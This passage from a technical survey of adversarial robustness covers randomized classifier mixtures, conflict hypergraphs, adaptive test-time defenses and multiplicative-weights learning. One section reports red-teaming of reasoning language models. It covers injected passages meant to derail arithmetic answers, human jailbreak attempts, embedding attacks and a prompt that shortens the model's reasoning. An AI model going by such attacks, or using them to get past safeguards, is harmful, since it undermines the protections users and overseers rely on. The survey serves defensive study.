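The risk is linear in $p$ on each side of 1/2, so its lowest value is at 0, 1/2 or 1. If $q>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$, the defender should choose between the classifiers by tossing a fair coin, which gives a risk of $(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)/2$. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better classifier. Vorobeychik and Li had found a similar rule for a defender facing an attacker who tries to copy its classifiers.

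The rule explains why Pinot and colleagues' method failed. Their second network had no robustness, so $\eta_2$ was about 1. Since $q$ cannot exceed $\eta_1$, mixing could help only if the attacker fooled the first network on more than half of the images. The ResNet-18 network in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 tests erred on 48.3 percent, so no choice of probabilities could have made the mixture better than the first network alone.

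For $M$ classifiers with risks $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that no mixture can have a risk below

$$\min_{k}\;\frac{\eta_k}{k}.$$

If all the risks equal $\eta$, the limit is $\eta/M$, because the defender must use some classifier with probability at least $1/M$, and an attacker who always targets that one succeeds at least $\eta/M$ of the time. A mixture is also never worse than its worst member, which isn't guaranteed for ensembles that average their members' scores.

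Their training method, BARRE, starts with an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each later network starts from the previous one's weights and trains on images altered to fool the whole current mixture. BARRE also periodically recomputes the best probabilities. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 and uses ARC, the attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag designed for mixtures.

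| Network | Single network | Mixture of independently trained networks | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 in each mixture) | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 (5) | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 (4) | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from mixing itself, since mixing networks trained separately from different random starting points already gains about 3 points. With four networks, BARRE was within 0.1 points of MRBoost, a deterministic ensemble that averages the outputs of all its members, and needed a quarter of the computation per query. MRBoost was 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images.

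These gains are far below the theoretical limit. If all four ResNet-18 networks were as robust as the first, the limit would allow an error as low as about 13 percent, but the mixture's error was 48 percent. An altered image that fools one network usually fools the others too, which keeps $q$ small. ARC only approximates the worst attack, and a mixture is harder to attack than a single network, so part of the measured gain may come from attacks that ARC missed.

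### Three labels and the conflict graph

The threshold argument fails with three or more labels, because a single number no longer describes the probabilities of all the labels. In *Robust Inference for Multiclass Classification*, Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2018) modeled this case as a zero-sum game and found that it differs starkly from the two-label case. They showed that a *hypergraph*, a graph whose edges can join more than two points, exactly describes both players' best strategies. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) built such hypergraphs from image datasets.

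Two data points are in *conflict* if they have different labels and the attacker can turn both into the same input. The *conflict graph* joins every such pair. The *conflict hypergraph* also joins each larger group of points with different labels that the attacker can turn into the same input.

Let $p_i$ be the share of the data at point $i$, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the classifier labels this point correctly under the worst attack. If a group of points has a shared input, the $q_i$ in the group cannot add up to more than 1, because the probabilities of the different labels at that input add up to 1. Conversely, some classifier achieves any set of $q_i$ that satisfies these constraints. The highest possible accuracy under attack is therefore the solution of a linear program:

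$$\max_q\sum_ip_iq_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i\ge0,\quad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\ \text{ for every conflicting group or single point } e.$$

A deterministic classifier must set each $q_i$ to 0 or 1, so the set of points it protects contains no conflicting pair. Its best accuracy is the largest share of the data that such a set can hold.

With two labels, every conflict joins a positive point to a negative one, and the defender can turn any randomized solution into a deterministic one. The defender draws $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then protects each positive point with $q_i>\alpha$ and each negative point with $q_j>1-\alpha$. The protected set never contains a conflicting pair, because their $q$ values would then add up to more than 1. Each point is protected with probability $q_i$, so the average accuracy over all $\alpha$ equals that of the randomized classifier, and some fixed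 $\alpha$ does at least as well.

### Three points in a triangle

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, and independently Dai and colleagues, found a small example of how three labels differ from two. Three equally common points with different labels are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move each by up to 1.1. Any two corners are less than 2.2 apart, so every pair is in conflict. But the attacker cannot move all three points to the same place, because the center of the triangle is $2/\sqrt3\approx1.155$ from each corner.

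A deterministic classifier can protect only one corner, so its risk is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can choose between two labels with equal probability wherever their balls overlap, and elsewhere give the label of the ball that contains the input. It then classifies each corner correctly at least half the time, and its risk is 1/2.

No classifier has a lower risk. The three constraints $q_1+q_2\le1$, $q_1+q_3\le1$ and $q_2+q_3\le1$ add up to $q_1+q_2+q_3\le3/2$, so the accuracy is at most 1/2. The attacker can enforce this limit by moving each point to the midpoint of one of its two sides, chosen by a coin toss. Two labels are then equally likely at every midpoint.

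The coin-tossing classifier is a mixture of six deterministic ones. Each ranks the three labels in a different order and outputs the highest-ranked label whose corner is within 1.1 of the input. Each protects only the corner it ranks first, so at any corner the attacker can fool four of the six if it can choose a different move for each. A single move to a midpoint fools only three. The matching penny gap is the difference between these fractions, 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6 at every corner. Each deterministic classifier has an error of 2/3 under attack, so the mixture's error is 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2.

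Randomizing helps only within a narrow range of attack strengths. If ε is below 1, no two points conflict, and the best deterministic classifier has zero risk. Once ε reaches 1.155, the attacker can move all three points to the center, and even the best randomized classifier has a risk of 2/3. The benefit also disappears if one label makes up at least half the data, because always predicting that label is then optimal.

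### Which data leave room for randomization

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, asked which other arrangements of points have this property. They proved that a finite set of points must contain at least one of three structures:

- **An uncovered clique:** a group of points that all conflict in pairs but have no input that the attacker can reach from all of them, as in the triangle.
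- **An odd hole:** a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of points, where each conflicts only with its two neighbors.
- **An odd anti-hole:** the reverse of such a ring, where each point conflicts with all the others except its two neighbors.

Randomizing helps for some assignment of probabilities to a set of points if and only if the set contains one of these structures. When the probabilities are fixed, as in a particular dataset, such a structure is necessary for randomizing to help but not sufficient. The structures can be found in polynomial time, but deciding whether the benefit reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general test exists unless P = NP.

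In a ring of five equally common points, a deterministic classifier can protect at most two, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can be correct half the time on every point, for a risk of 1/2. Three labels are enough, such as A, B, A, B, C in order around the ring.

The distance measure also matters. In the max norm, which most CIFAR-10 tests use, the perturbation sets are boxes. If every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a common point, because the same is true of intervals along each coordinate. Uncovered cliques such as the triangle therefore cannot occur, which leaves only odd holes and anti-holes.

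The benefit can be much larger than in these examples. Suppose there are $K$ equally common labels with one point each, placed at distance 1 from the origin along $K$ perpendicular axes, and $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt2$. The attacker can move any two points to the same place, but never three. Under attack, a deterministic classifier can get only one point right, while a randomized one can be right half the time on every point. With ten labels, randomizing lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.5. The difference approaches 1/2 as $K$ grows. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that differences this large are also possible in the max norm.

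### Computed limits for real images

On real images, randomized classifiers appear to have much less room to improve on deterministic ones. Dai and colleagues computed lower bounds on the risk of any classifier, randomized or not, for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an attacker limited by Euclidean distance. The full linear program was too large for all ten classes, so they included only conflicts among up to two, three or four images. Leaving out constraints makes the defender's task easier, so the results are still valid lower bounds.

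They also needed an upper bound on the risk of the best deterministic classifier, so they generalized the Caro–Wei theorem, which guarantees a conflict-free set of a certain size. The theorem's proof puts the images in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with. An image with $d$ conflicts is kept with probability $1/(d+1)$, so some conflict-free set is at least as large as the sum of these probabilities.

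At the attack strengths used in practice, the two bounds nearly met, so randomizing could improve the best possible classifier only slightly. At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, including about 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four didn't change the lower bound. In tests with only three classes, conflicts among three images mattered only when the lowest possible risk exceeded 0.4. The bounds moved apart at ε of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10, so randomizing could help more against stronger attacks.

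Trained networks were far from these limits. On three CIFAR-10 classes, an adversarially trained network had an error of about 0.6, compared with 0.67 for random guessing, at an attack strength where the lowest possible error was close to zero. The limits apply only to the training images. New images may fall between them, so the lowest possible error on all images could be higher. Even so, better training or larger networks could reduce the error far more than randomizing the best possible classifier could.

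A network trained with cross-entropy outputs a probability for each label, but drawing the label at random from these probabilities can give a higher adversarial risk than always choosing the most probable label. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, show that the best robust classifier for this loss maximizes the average of $\log q_i$ under the same constraints as before. If two points conflict and hold 70 and 30 percent of the data, the best probabilities for this loss are 0.7 and 0.3. Drawing the label from them gives an adversarial risk of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while always choosing the more common label gives 0.3.

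### Replacing random draws with a vote

A defender with a good randomized classifier may still want the same input to get the same label every time, partly because fresh random draws help attackers who can retry. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, propose drawing the random values $t$ times in advance, storing them, and taking a majority vote over the $t$ resulting classifiers.

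If the randomized classifier errs with probability below $1/2-\eta$ on every altered version of an example, a large enough vote is very likely to be right on all of them. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of altered versions, $|\mathcal A|$:

$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the vote's adversarial risk is then at most $\delta$ plus the share of examples on which the randomized classifier's worst-case error is $1/2-\eta$ or more. If the randomized classifier has risk $r$, that share is at most $2r/(1-2\eta)$. For example, a risk of 10 percent could become 25 percent when $\eta=0.1$. With two labels, the threshold theorem avoids this loss by using the best cutoff, whereas a majority vote always uses one half. With three or more labels, some loss may be unavoidable, as in the triangle, where any deterministic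 replacement raises the risk from 1/2 to at least 2/3.

The required number of draws is also impractical for images. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions. With $\eta=0.1$, the formula then gives more than 80 million draws.

In their experiment, Ahmadi and colleagues started from a defense that replaces some of a network's filters with random ones and draws new filters for each query. They instead trained only 11 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and took a majority vote. The table compares this vote with one over 30 fresh draws from the original defense on CIFAR-10.

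| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| One-step attack | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| 20-step PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed version did slightly better on every test, although it required training 11 networks. But AutoAttack did less damage to both versions than the one-step attack, which is normally much weaker. This suggests AutoAttack wasn't working properly against either defense, so an attack designed for the vote might lower its accuracy considerably.

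## 2020–2026: Defenses that adapt after the attack arrives

The defenders in the previous section chose a classifier, or a mixture of classifiers, before any input arrived. Other defenders also act after the input arrives, by cleaning up the image or adjusting the network to it before choosing a label. This seems to give the defender the last move.

### An adaptive rule is a classifier

Let $A$ be the adaptation rule, which turns a submitted input $x'$ into a model $A(x')$. The system labels $x'$ with that model, so its output is

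$$g(x')=A(x')(x').$$

The defender fixes $g$ by choosing $A$, and $g$ gives every input one label. It is therefore an ordinary classifier with adversarial risk $R_\varepsilon(g)$, and an attacker who knows $A$ still moves second. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) uses the same construction to turn any learner that adapts to a single test input into a fixed classifier with the same error.

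Adaptation can still help, because $g$ may be a better classifier than the network it started from, just as a larger network may be. But the attacker still responds to $g$, unless one of the following holds:

- The rule sees a batch of inputs together, so the label of one input depends on the others.
- The system draws random values after the attacker has moved and keeps them hidden. Then $g$ is a randomized classifier.
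- The attacker cannot afford to run $g$ on enough candidate inputs, or the defender can run a larger computation after the input arrives than any model fixed in advance could contain.
- Somebody supplies correct labels for recent attacks. These usually come too late for the input in question and help only against later ones.

### Nine adaptive defenses under attack

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines nine defenses that mostly adapt to one image at a time. The paper distinguishes *input purification*, which alters the image before a fixed network reads it, from *model adaptation*, which alters the network's parameters or internal activations. All nine defenses run an iterative algorithm on each input. Seven also use an auxiliary network, three use randomness, and one compares the image with other images.

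Croce and colleagues built a separate white-box attack for each defense from known techniques, such as running PGD through the whole procedure, averaging over random draws, and transferring attacks from the underlying static network. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, except against the defense that corrects each layer's activations, where the limit was 2/255.

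| What the defense does to each input | Running time | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the new test | Static network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the network's first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Lowers confidence in all classes at once | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Passes features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
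| Makes the image look unaltered to a separate detector | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Does the same with a detector used in training the network | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrects each layer's activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Makes the network treat two versions of the image alike | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

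Adaptation weakened four of the five networks that were already robust and improved none of them. The other four of the nine networks started with little or no robustness. The largest gain, from zero to 33.7 percent, came from a method related to the diffusion purification that Lucas and colleagues tested with fixed noise. This method makes the network 176 times slower to run, and adversarial training alone gives more robustness without that slowdown.

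The defense in the first row shows most directly why adapting need not change the game. It raises a network's confidence in its own first guess but doesn't change the guess, apart from rare rounding errors, so $g$ assigns nearly the same labels as the static network. The adjustment only flattens the loss, which hinders attacks that rely on confidence scores. An attack that used only the final labels reduced the accuracy of both versions to 66.6 percent.

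Several of the original tests also overstated robustness because the researchers attacked the static network with AutoAttack and passed the results to the adaptive defense. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so against a robust network most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. For the differential-equation defense, this test gave an accuracy of 60.9 percent. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the altered images with the highest loss, including those that had not fooled the static network, and accuracy fell to 52.2 percent.

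A slow defense also slows every step of an attack, and Croce and colleagues suggest that this could become an advantage if it burdens the attacker more than the defender. The slowdown wasn't enough to stop their attacks. Against the defense that lowers confidence in all classes, they prepared some of the attacks on a faster version that ran 5 steps of adaptation instead of 20, and the altered images still worked on the full version.

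### Learning from a whole batch

A defender who sees many inputs at once has information that no single input contains. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a guarantee for this case even though the attacker may submit any inputs. The defender first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labeled examples. The attacker, who knows $h$ and the defender's algorithm, then chooses $n$ test inputs. Finally, the defender decides which inputs to classify and which to reject.

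The defender needs both the batch and the ability to reject inputs. An attacker who finds one error can submit it repeatedly, and a defender who examines each copy separately has no reason to be suspicious.

Suppose the positive examples form an unknown interval on a line, and all the training examples are negative. The defender rejects every stretch of the line that contains more than 10 test inputs and no training examples, and labels everything else negative. The defender then gets at most 10 answers wrong. The true interval contains no training examples, so if it held more than 10 test inputs, the defender would have rejected all of it.

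The general algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another classifier in the family that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains why few errors remain. If $h$ were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the search could find the correct classifier. This assumes that the family contains the correct classifier.

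The guarantee depends on the family's *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For intervals $d=2$, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. With high probability, the share of test inputs that the defender accepts and mislabels, plus the share of natural inputs it would reject, is at most of order

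$$\sqrt{d/n},$$

ignoring logarithms. For intervals and 20,000 examples this is 1 percent, whereas ordinary learning, with test data like the training data, achieves an error of order $d/n$, or 0.01 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable here. They cannot limit the share of all test inputs that the defender rejects, since the attacker may submit nothing but nonsense.

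Montasser and colleagues return to an attacker with a perturbation set, and their defender has to label everything. It picks a classifier from the family that meets two conditions. The classifier labels the training examples correctly, and it gives each altered test input the same label as every point from which the attacker could have started. The unseen original is one of those points, so the classifier treats the altered input and the original alike. Its errors on the altered batch are then errors on ordinary data, which ordinary learning theory can bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of errors is at most

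$$\frac{d\log_2(2n)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is 1.5 percent.

This guarantee requires some classifier in the family to have zero adversarial risk at radius $2\varepsilon$, although the attacker can move inputs by only $\varepsilon$. If the two classes are $3\varepsilon$ apart, for example, a boundary halfway between them withstands the attacker, but the guarantee doesn't apply. When no classifier has zero adversarial risk at radius $2\varepsilon$, the bound is twice the lowest risk at that radius plus a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

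In both games the attacker knows the defender's rule and could run it on any batch in advance, so the defender can't rely on surprise. The defender gains because the attacker has to cause errors on many inputs in the batch at once. An elaborate alteration that fools the defender on one input in 10,000 hardly raises the error rate. Montasser and colleagues considered turning their method into a fixed classifier by filling the rest of the batch with training examples, but their proof then fails because the attacker knows which input counts and can put all the effort into that one.

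### A fixed classifier catches up

In 2021 the batch method seemed to have a huge advantage, because the best known bound for fixed classifiers could require a number of examples exponential in $d$. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed that advantage. They prove that a fixed classifier can reach an error of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

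for any perturbation set, provided that some classifier in the family has zero adversarial risk at the attacker's actual radius. This is the best rate possible even without an attacker.

Their method trains a robust classifier on each subset of the training data and takes a majority vote. The proof bounds its error by leaving out one example at a time. If the vote among classifiers trained without example $i$ fails on some altered version of it, at least half of those classifiers, and so at least a quarter of the classifiers from all subsets, are wrong there. Every classifier trained with example $i$ is right there, so an error means that the classifier's subset omitted $i$. A family with VC dimension $d$ cannot produce enough different patterns of errors for the vote to fail in this way on more than $60d$ examples. With $d=10$ and 10,000 examples, the expected risk is at most about 6 percent.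 This bound is weaker than the 1.5 percent above, but it requires neither a batch nor the doubled radius.

The remaining obstacle is computation. Using all $2^n$ subsets is impossible, and although a random sample of them is enough, its size may have to be exponential in $d$. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that Montasser independently obtained the same rate slightly earlier. He also proved that, for some families, any method that can only call a robust training procedure as a black box needs a number of calls roughly exponential in $d$. The new result doesn't replace Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee, because their attacker isn't limited to a perturbation set.

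### Batch defenses on neural networks

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested defenses that update a network with the inputs they receive. Altering a batch of inputs also changes the updated network, so an attacker who fools the current network may fail against the updated one. The paper's *greedy model space attack* therefore works in rounds. In each round, the attacker runs the defense on the current altered batch, adds the resulting network to a collection, and alters the batch again to fool the whole collection. The attacker then uses the best batch from any round.

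The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. The middle column uses AutoAttack images prepared on a fixed network, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any attack in the study.

| Defense | Adversarial training alone | Defense, AutoAttack | Defense, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC: retrains on stored examples similar to the input | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
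| DENT: adjusts some parameters to make predictions more confident | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| DANN: learns features common to training and test images | 39.5% | 66.6% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining with fresh randomness | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

DENT's designers reported gains of more than 20 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues found gains of less than 3. They also broke DENT completely when the attacker could collect inputs first and choose the order to submit them in. When inputs can affect one another's labels, the defender has more to learn from, but the attacker also has more to manipulate.

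They also tried a version of Rejectron that needs no labels on photographs of traffic signs. It worked against images prepared with PGD, but it accepted images from another standard attack, which caused many errors. It also rejected every test image with harmless changes such as slightly higher brightness. The theory covers families of classifiers with limited VC dimension and guarantees little for a network this flexible.

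Only the last defense in the table clearly improved on adversarial training. After each batch arrives, the defender trains a new network from scratch with new random values. The attacker prepared the batch on ten networks trained in the same way, but the attack didn't transfer well to the new one. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the attacker not knowing the random values. If they are right, the defender could instead train several networks in advance and pick one at random for each batch, which is a mixture like those in the previous section. Dbouk and Shanbhag gained only about 3 points by mixing independently trained networks, but they tested against an attack designed for mixtures. Part of the 9-point gain here may therefore reflect a weaker attack.

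### What a larger computation can add

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares defenses whose answers come from a published model with *active* defenses, which compute their answers after the inputs arrive. Every player is a circuit of limited size, and the attacker may submit any inputs. The defender can succeed either by answering most inputs correctly (mitigation) or by flagging the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones (detection).

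They prove that for any learnable classification task, either a single attack of size about $S$ defeats every defender smaller than about $\sqrt S$, or a published defense of size about $S$ withstands every attacker smaller than about $\sqrt S$. The proof sets up a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders. By von Neumann's theorem the game has a value, and each side can nearly achieve it by mixing relatively few small circuits. A single circuit of size about $S$ can carry out such a mixture. If the value favors the attacker, the attacker's mixture is the universal attack. Otherwise, the defender publishes an ordinary classifier and uses its own mixture to detect attacks, for instance by flagging inputs on which the classifier and the mixture disagree.

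The guarantees can be weak. With one choice of constants, the defense either keeps the error below 25 percent or flags attacks at a rate only 0.00005 away from the natural rate. A defender would need a very large number of inputs to notice that difference.

Detection by disagreement works because each input has one correct label. When a task has many valid answers, two systems can disagree and both be right. Gluch and colleagues construct a task like this where an active defense succeeds and every published model of limited size fails. Each question has a level, and a valid answer to a question at level $\ell$ must itself be a question at level $\ell+\sqrt\ell$ or higher. Raising the level takes a long computation whose steps nobody can skip or run in parallel. Half of the questions are encrypted so the defender cannot see their level.

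Suppose training allows about a million steps. The attacker gives the model a question, then keeps submitting each answer as the next question. After a few thousand rounds the questions reach a level that training never reached, and the model fails. The attacker holds the key to its own encrypted questions, so it can check each answer and find the first failure. An active defender starts from the question it receives, so at level 1,000,000 it has to add only 1,000 steps, which it can do without decrypting the question.

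The reduction to a fixed classifier still holds in principle. Gluch and colleagues point out that the defender could publish the whole active procedure as its model if the procedure fit within the size limit, so their result depends on the procedure being too large. The defense works even when the attacker uses about as much computation as the defender spent on training. Even if the attacker knows what the active defender will do, it finds no batch that makes the defender fail without revealing the attack. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and concerns a separate computation that never uses the trained model. It therefore supports the general idea that late computation can help, but it doesn't model a network that reasons for longer.

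### Longer reasoning in language models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested that second case on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason step by step before answering. They varied the amount of reasoning and did no adversarial training against the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker, who wanted the model to answer 42 or add 1 to the correct result. When the attacker filled the passage with examples of the wrong behavior, longer passages worked better, but at any given length the attack's success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer.

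Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little from one another. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36 percent of the time at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest.

More reasoning did not always help. Where the policy was ambiguous, an automated attacker soon found a wording that removed the obvious harmful intent, and attack success rates did not fall with more reasoning. An attacker with access to the model's internals could insert arbitrary numerical vectors in place of words, and with enough of these the attack nearly always worked. Zaremba and colleagues also found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. This shows that an attacker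 may influence how much the defender computes, though the defender can watch for unusually short reasoning.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit varies because extra computation helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. In its experiments, less robust models also began to benefit when the attacker could make only smaller changes.

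The benefit also depends on what the attacker can see. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, as long as their reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could see the reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding it may not be enough if the model calls outside tools while it reasons, or if the attacker can trick the model into revealing its reasoning.

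## 1996–2026: No-regret learning when the game is repeated

A defender who learns the correct labels only after an attack can still use them to defend against later attacks. Suppose an email provider runs one of several spam filters each day and learns each evening how much spam every filter would have let through. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), Freund and Schapire analyzed a rule the provider could use to choose the next day's filter, with a guarantee that holds whatever the spammers do.

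### Weighting filters by their past losses

The defender gives each of $N$ filters a weight, initially 1, and in round $t$ draws a filter with probability $p_t(i)$ proportional to its weight $w_t(i)$. The attacker may know these probabilities but not the draw. Afterwards the defender learns the loss $\ell_t(i)$, between 0 and 1, that each filter had or would have had on that day's messages, and updates the weights:

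$$w_{t+1}(i)=w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_t(i)}.$$

Researchers call this rule *multiplicative weights*. The number $\eta$ sets how quickly the defender loses trust in a filter that does badly.

To bound the regret, let $L$ be the defender's total expected loss over $T$ rounds and $L^*$ the total loss of the best single filter. If the defender's expected loss in a round is $\bar\ell_t$, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma shows that the round multiplies the sum of all weights by at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t+\eta^2/8}$. The sum therefore ends at no more than $N e^{-\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$. It cannot be smaller than the weight of the best filter, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Taking logarithms gives

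$$L-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right side is smallest when $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and the average regret per round is then at most

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}.$$

With 100 filters and 10,000 rounds, $\Delta$ is about 0.015, so the defender's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed filter by at most 1.5 percentage points. (Freund and Schapire's own version of the bound gives 3.1 points.) The best $\eta$ is about 0.06, so a filter that fails completely in one round loses only about 6 percent of its weight. The bound depends more on the number of rounds than on the number of filters. Using a million filters would raise it only to 2.6 points, while 100 filters and 100 rounds would give 15 points.

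### Approaching the value of the game

Freund and Schapire give three reasons to learn a mixture instead of computing the optimal one in advance. The defender may not know the payoffs, the game may be too large to solve, and the opponent may not be trying to do as much damage as possible. In that last case the defender can do better than the value of the game.

In a zero-sum game with value $v$, a defender whose average regret is at most $\Delta$ has an average loss of at most $v+\Delta$. The optimal mixture of filters would lose at most $v$ per round against any attacks, and at least one filter in it does as well as the mixture against the attacks that came. The defender's average loss exceeds that filter's by at most $\Delta$.

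This also leads to a proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose the attacker plays a best response $q_t$ to the defender's mixture $p_t$ in every round, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be the averages of the two players' strategies. Then

$$\max_q L(\bar p,q)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\max_q L(p_t,q)\;=\;\frac1T\sum_t L(p_t,q_t)\;\le\;\min_p L(p,\bar q)+\Delta.$$

The first step holds because an attacker who can reply to each $p_t$ separately does at least as much damage as one who must use the same reply throughout. The last step is the regret bound. The left end is at least what the defender loses by leading, and $\min_p L(p,\bar q)$ is at most what the attacker can guarantee by leading. The duality gap is therefore at most $\Delta$, and since $\Delta$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, the gap must be zero. The lecture notes *Zero-sum Game + Boosting* give the same argument for any algorithm whose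 average regret shrinks to zero.

Unlike the geometric proof, this one also produces strategies, $\bar p$ and $\bar q$, that are both within $\Delta$ of optimal. The guarantee covers only these averages, and the mixture from the final round may be worse.

### Retraining on the latest attack

A defender who prepares only for the previous day's attack has no such guarantee. In the example below, spammers have three tricks and the defender has three filters. The table gives the share of spam that gets through.

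| | Misspelled words | Text in a picture | Text behind a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling filter | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Picture filter | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Link filter | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

This is rock-paper-scissors, with a tie counting as half a loss. If the spammers see the spelling filter, they put their text in pictures. When the defender switches to the picture filter, they move the text behind links. When the defender installs the link filter, they go back to misspelling, and the defender brings back the spelling filter. All the spam gets through every day, although any one filter, left in place, would have stopped half of the same messages.

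The value of this game is 1/2. With multiplicative weights, at most 50.7 percent of the spam gets through on average over 10,000 rounds. As with any mixture, this holds only if the spammers don't see each day's draw before they write.

### Robust classifiers from ordinary training

The defender can also play the repeated game against a simulated attacker before deploying anything. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, assume that each training example has at most $m$ altered versions. They also assume an *oracle*, here an ordinary training procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any weighted data set. The simulated attacker puts weights on the altered versions, and the method repeats three steps:

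1. Train a classifier on the altered versions with their current weights.
2. Multiply the weight of every version that the classifier gets wrong by $1+\eta$.
3. Rescale the weights so that those for each original example add up to 1.

The defender then draws one of the resulting classifiers at random for each query. In this method the attacker has low regret and the defender plays a best response in every round, so each classifier has an error of at most $v$ on the weighted data it was trained on. Because the attacker's regret is low, no fixed choice of altered versions would have caused many more errors than the changing weights did. The mixture's adversarial risk on the training examples is therefore close to $v$.

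Feige and colleagues' theorem requires $4n\ln m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on $n$ examples with $m$ versions each. But the weights for each example form a separate learning problem. With the exponential update, the bound $\Delta$ applies to each problem, so $\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds are enough. For 1,000 examples with ten versions each and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this reduces the number of rounds from about 3.7 million to 461. The number of versions is a harder limit, because the method stores a weight for each one. The method therefore suits a spammer with a few dozen tricks better than an attacker who can change every pixel of an image.

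Nobody can guarantee that training a neural network finds the best weights. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, therefore assume only that training always comes within a factor $\alpha$ of the lowest possible loss. Their simulated attacker uses multiplicative weights to choose among $m$ ways of corrupting images. If $\tau$ is the lowest worst-case loss of any single network, the mixture's worst-case loss is at most

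$$\alpha\,\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}}.$$

This attacker is weaker than Feige and colleagues', because it picks one corruption for the whole data set.

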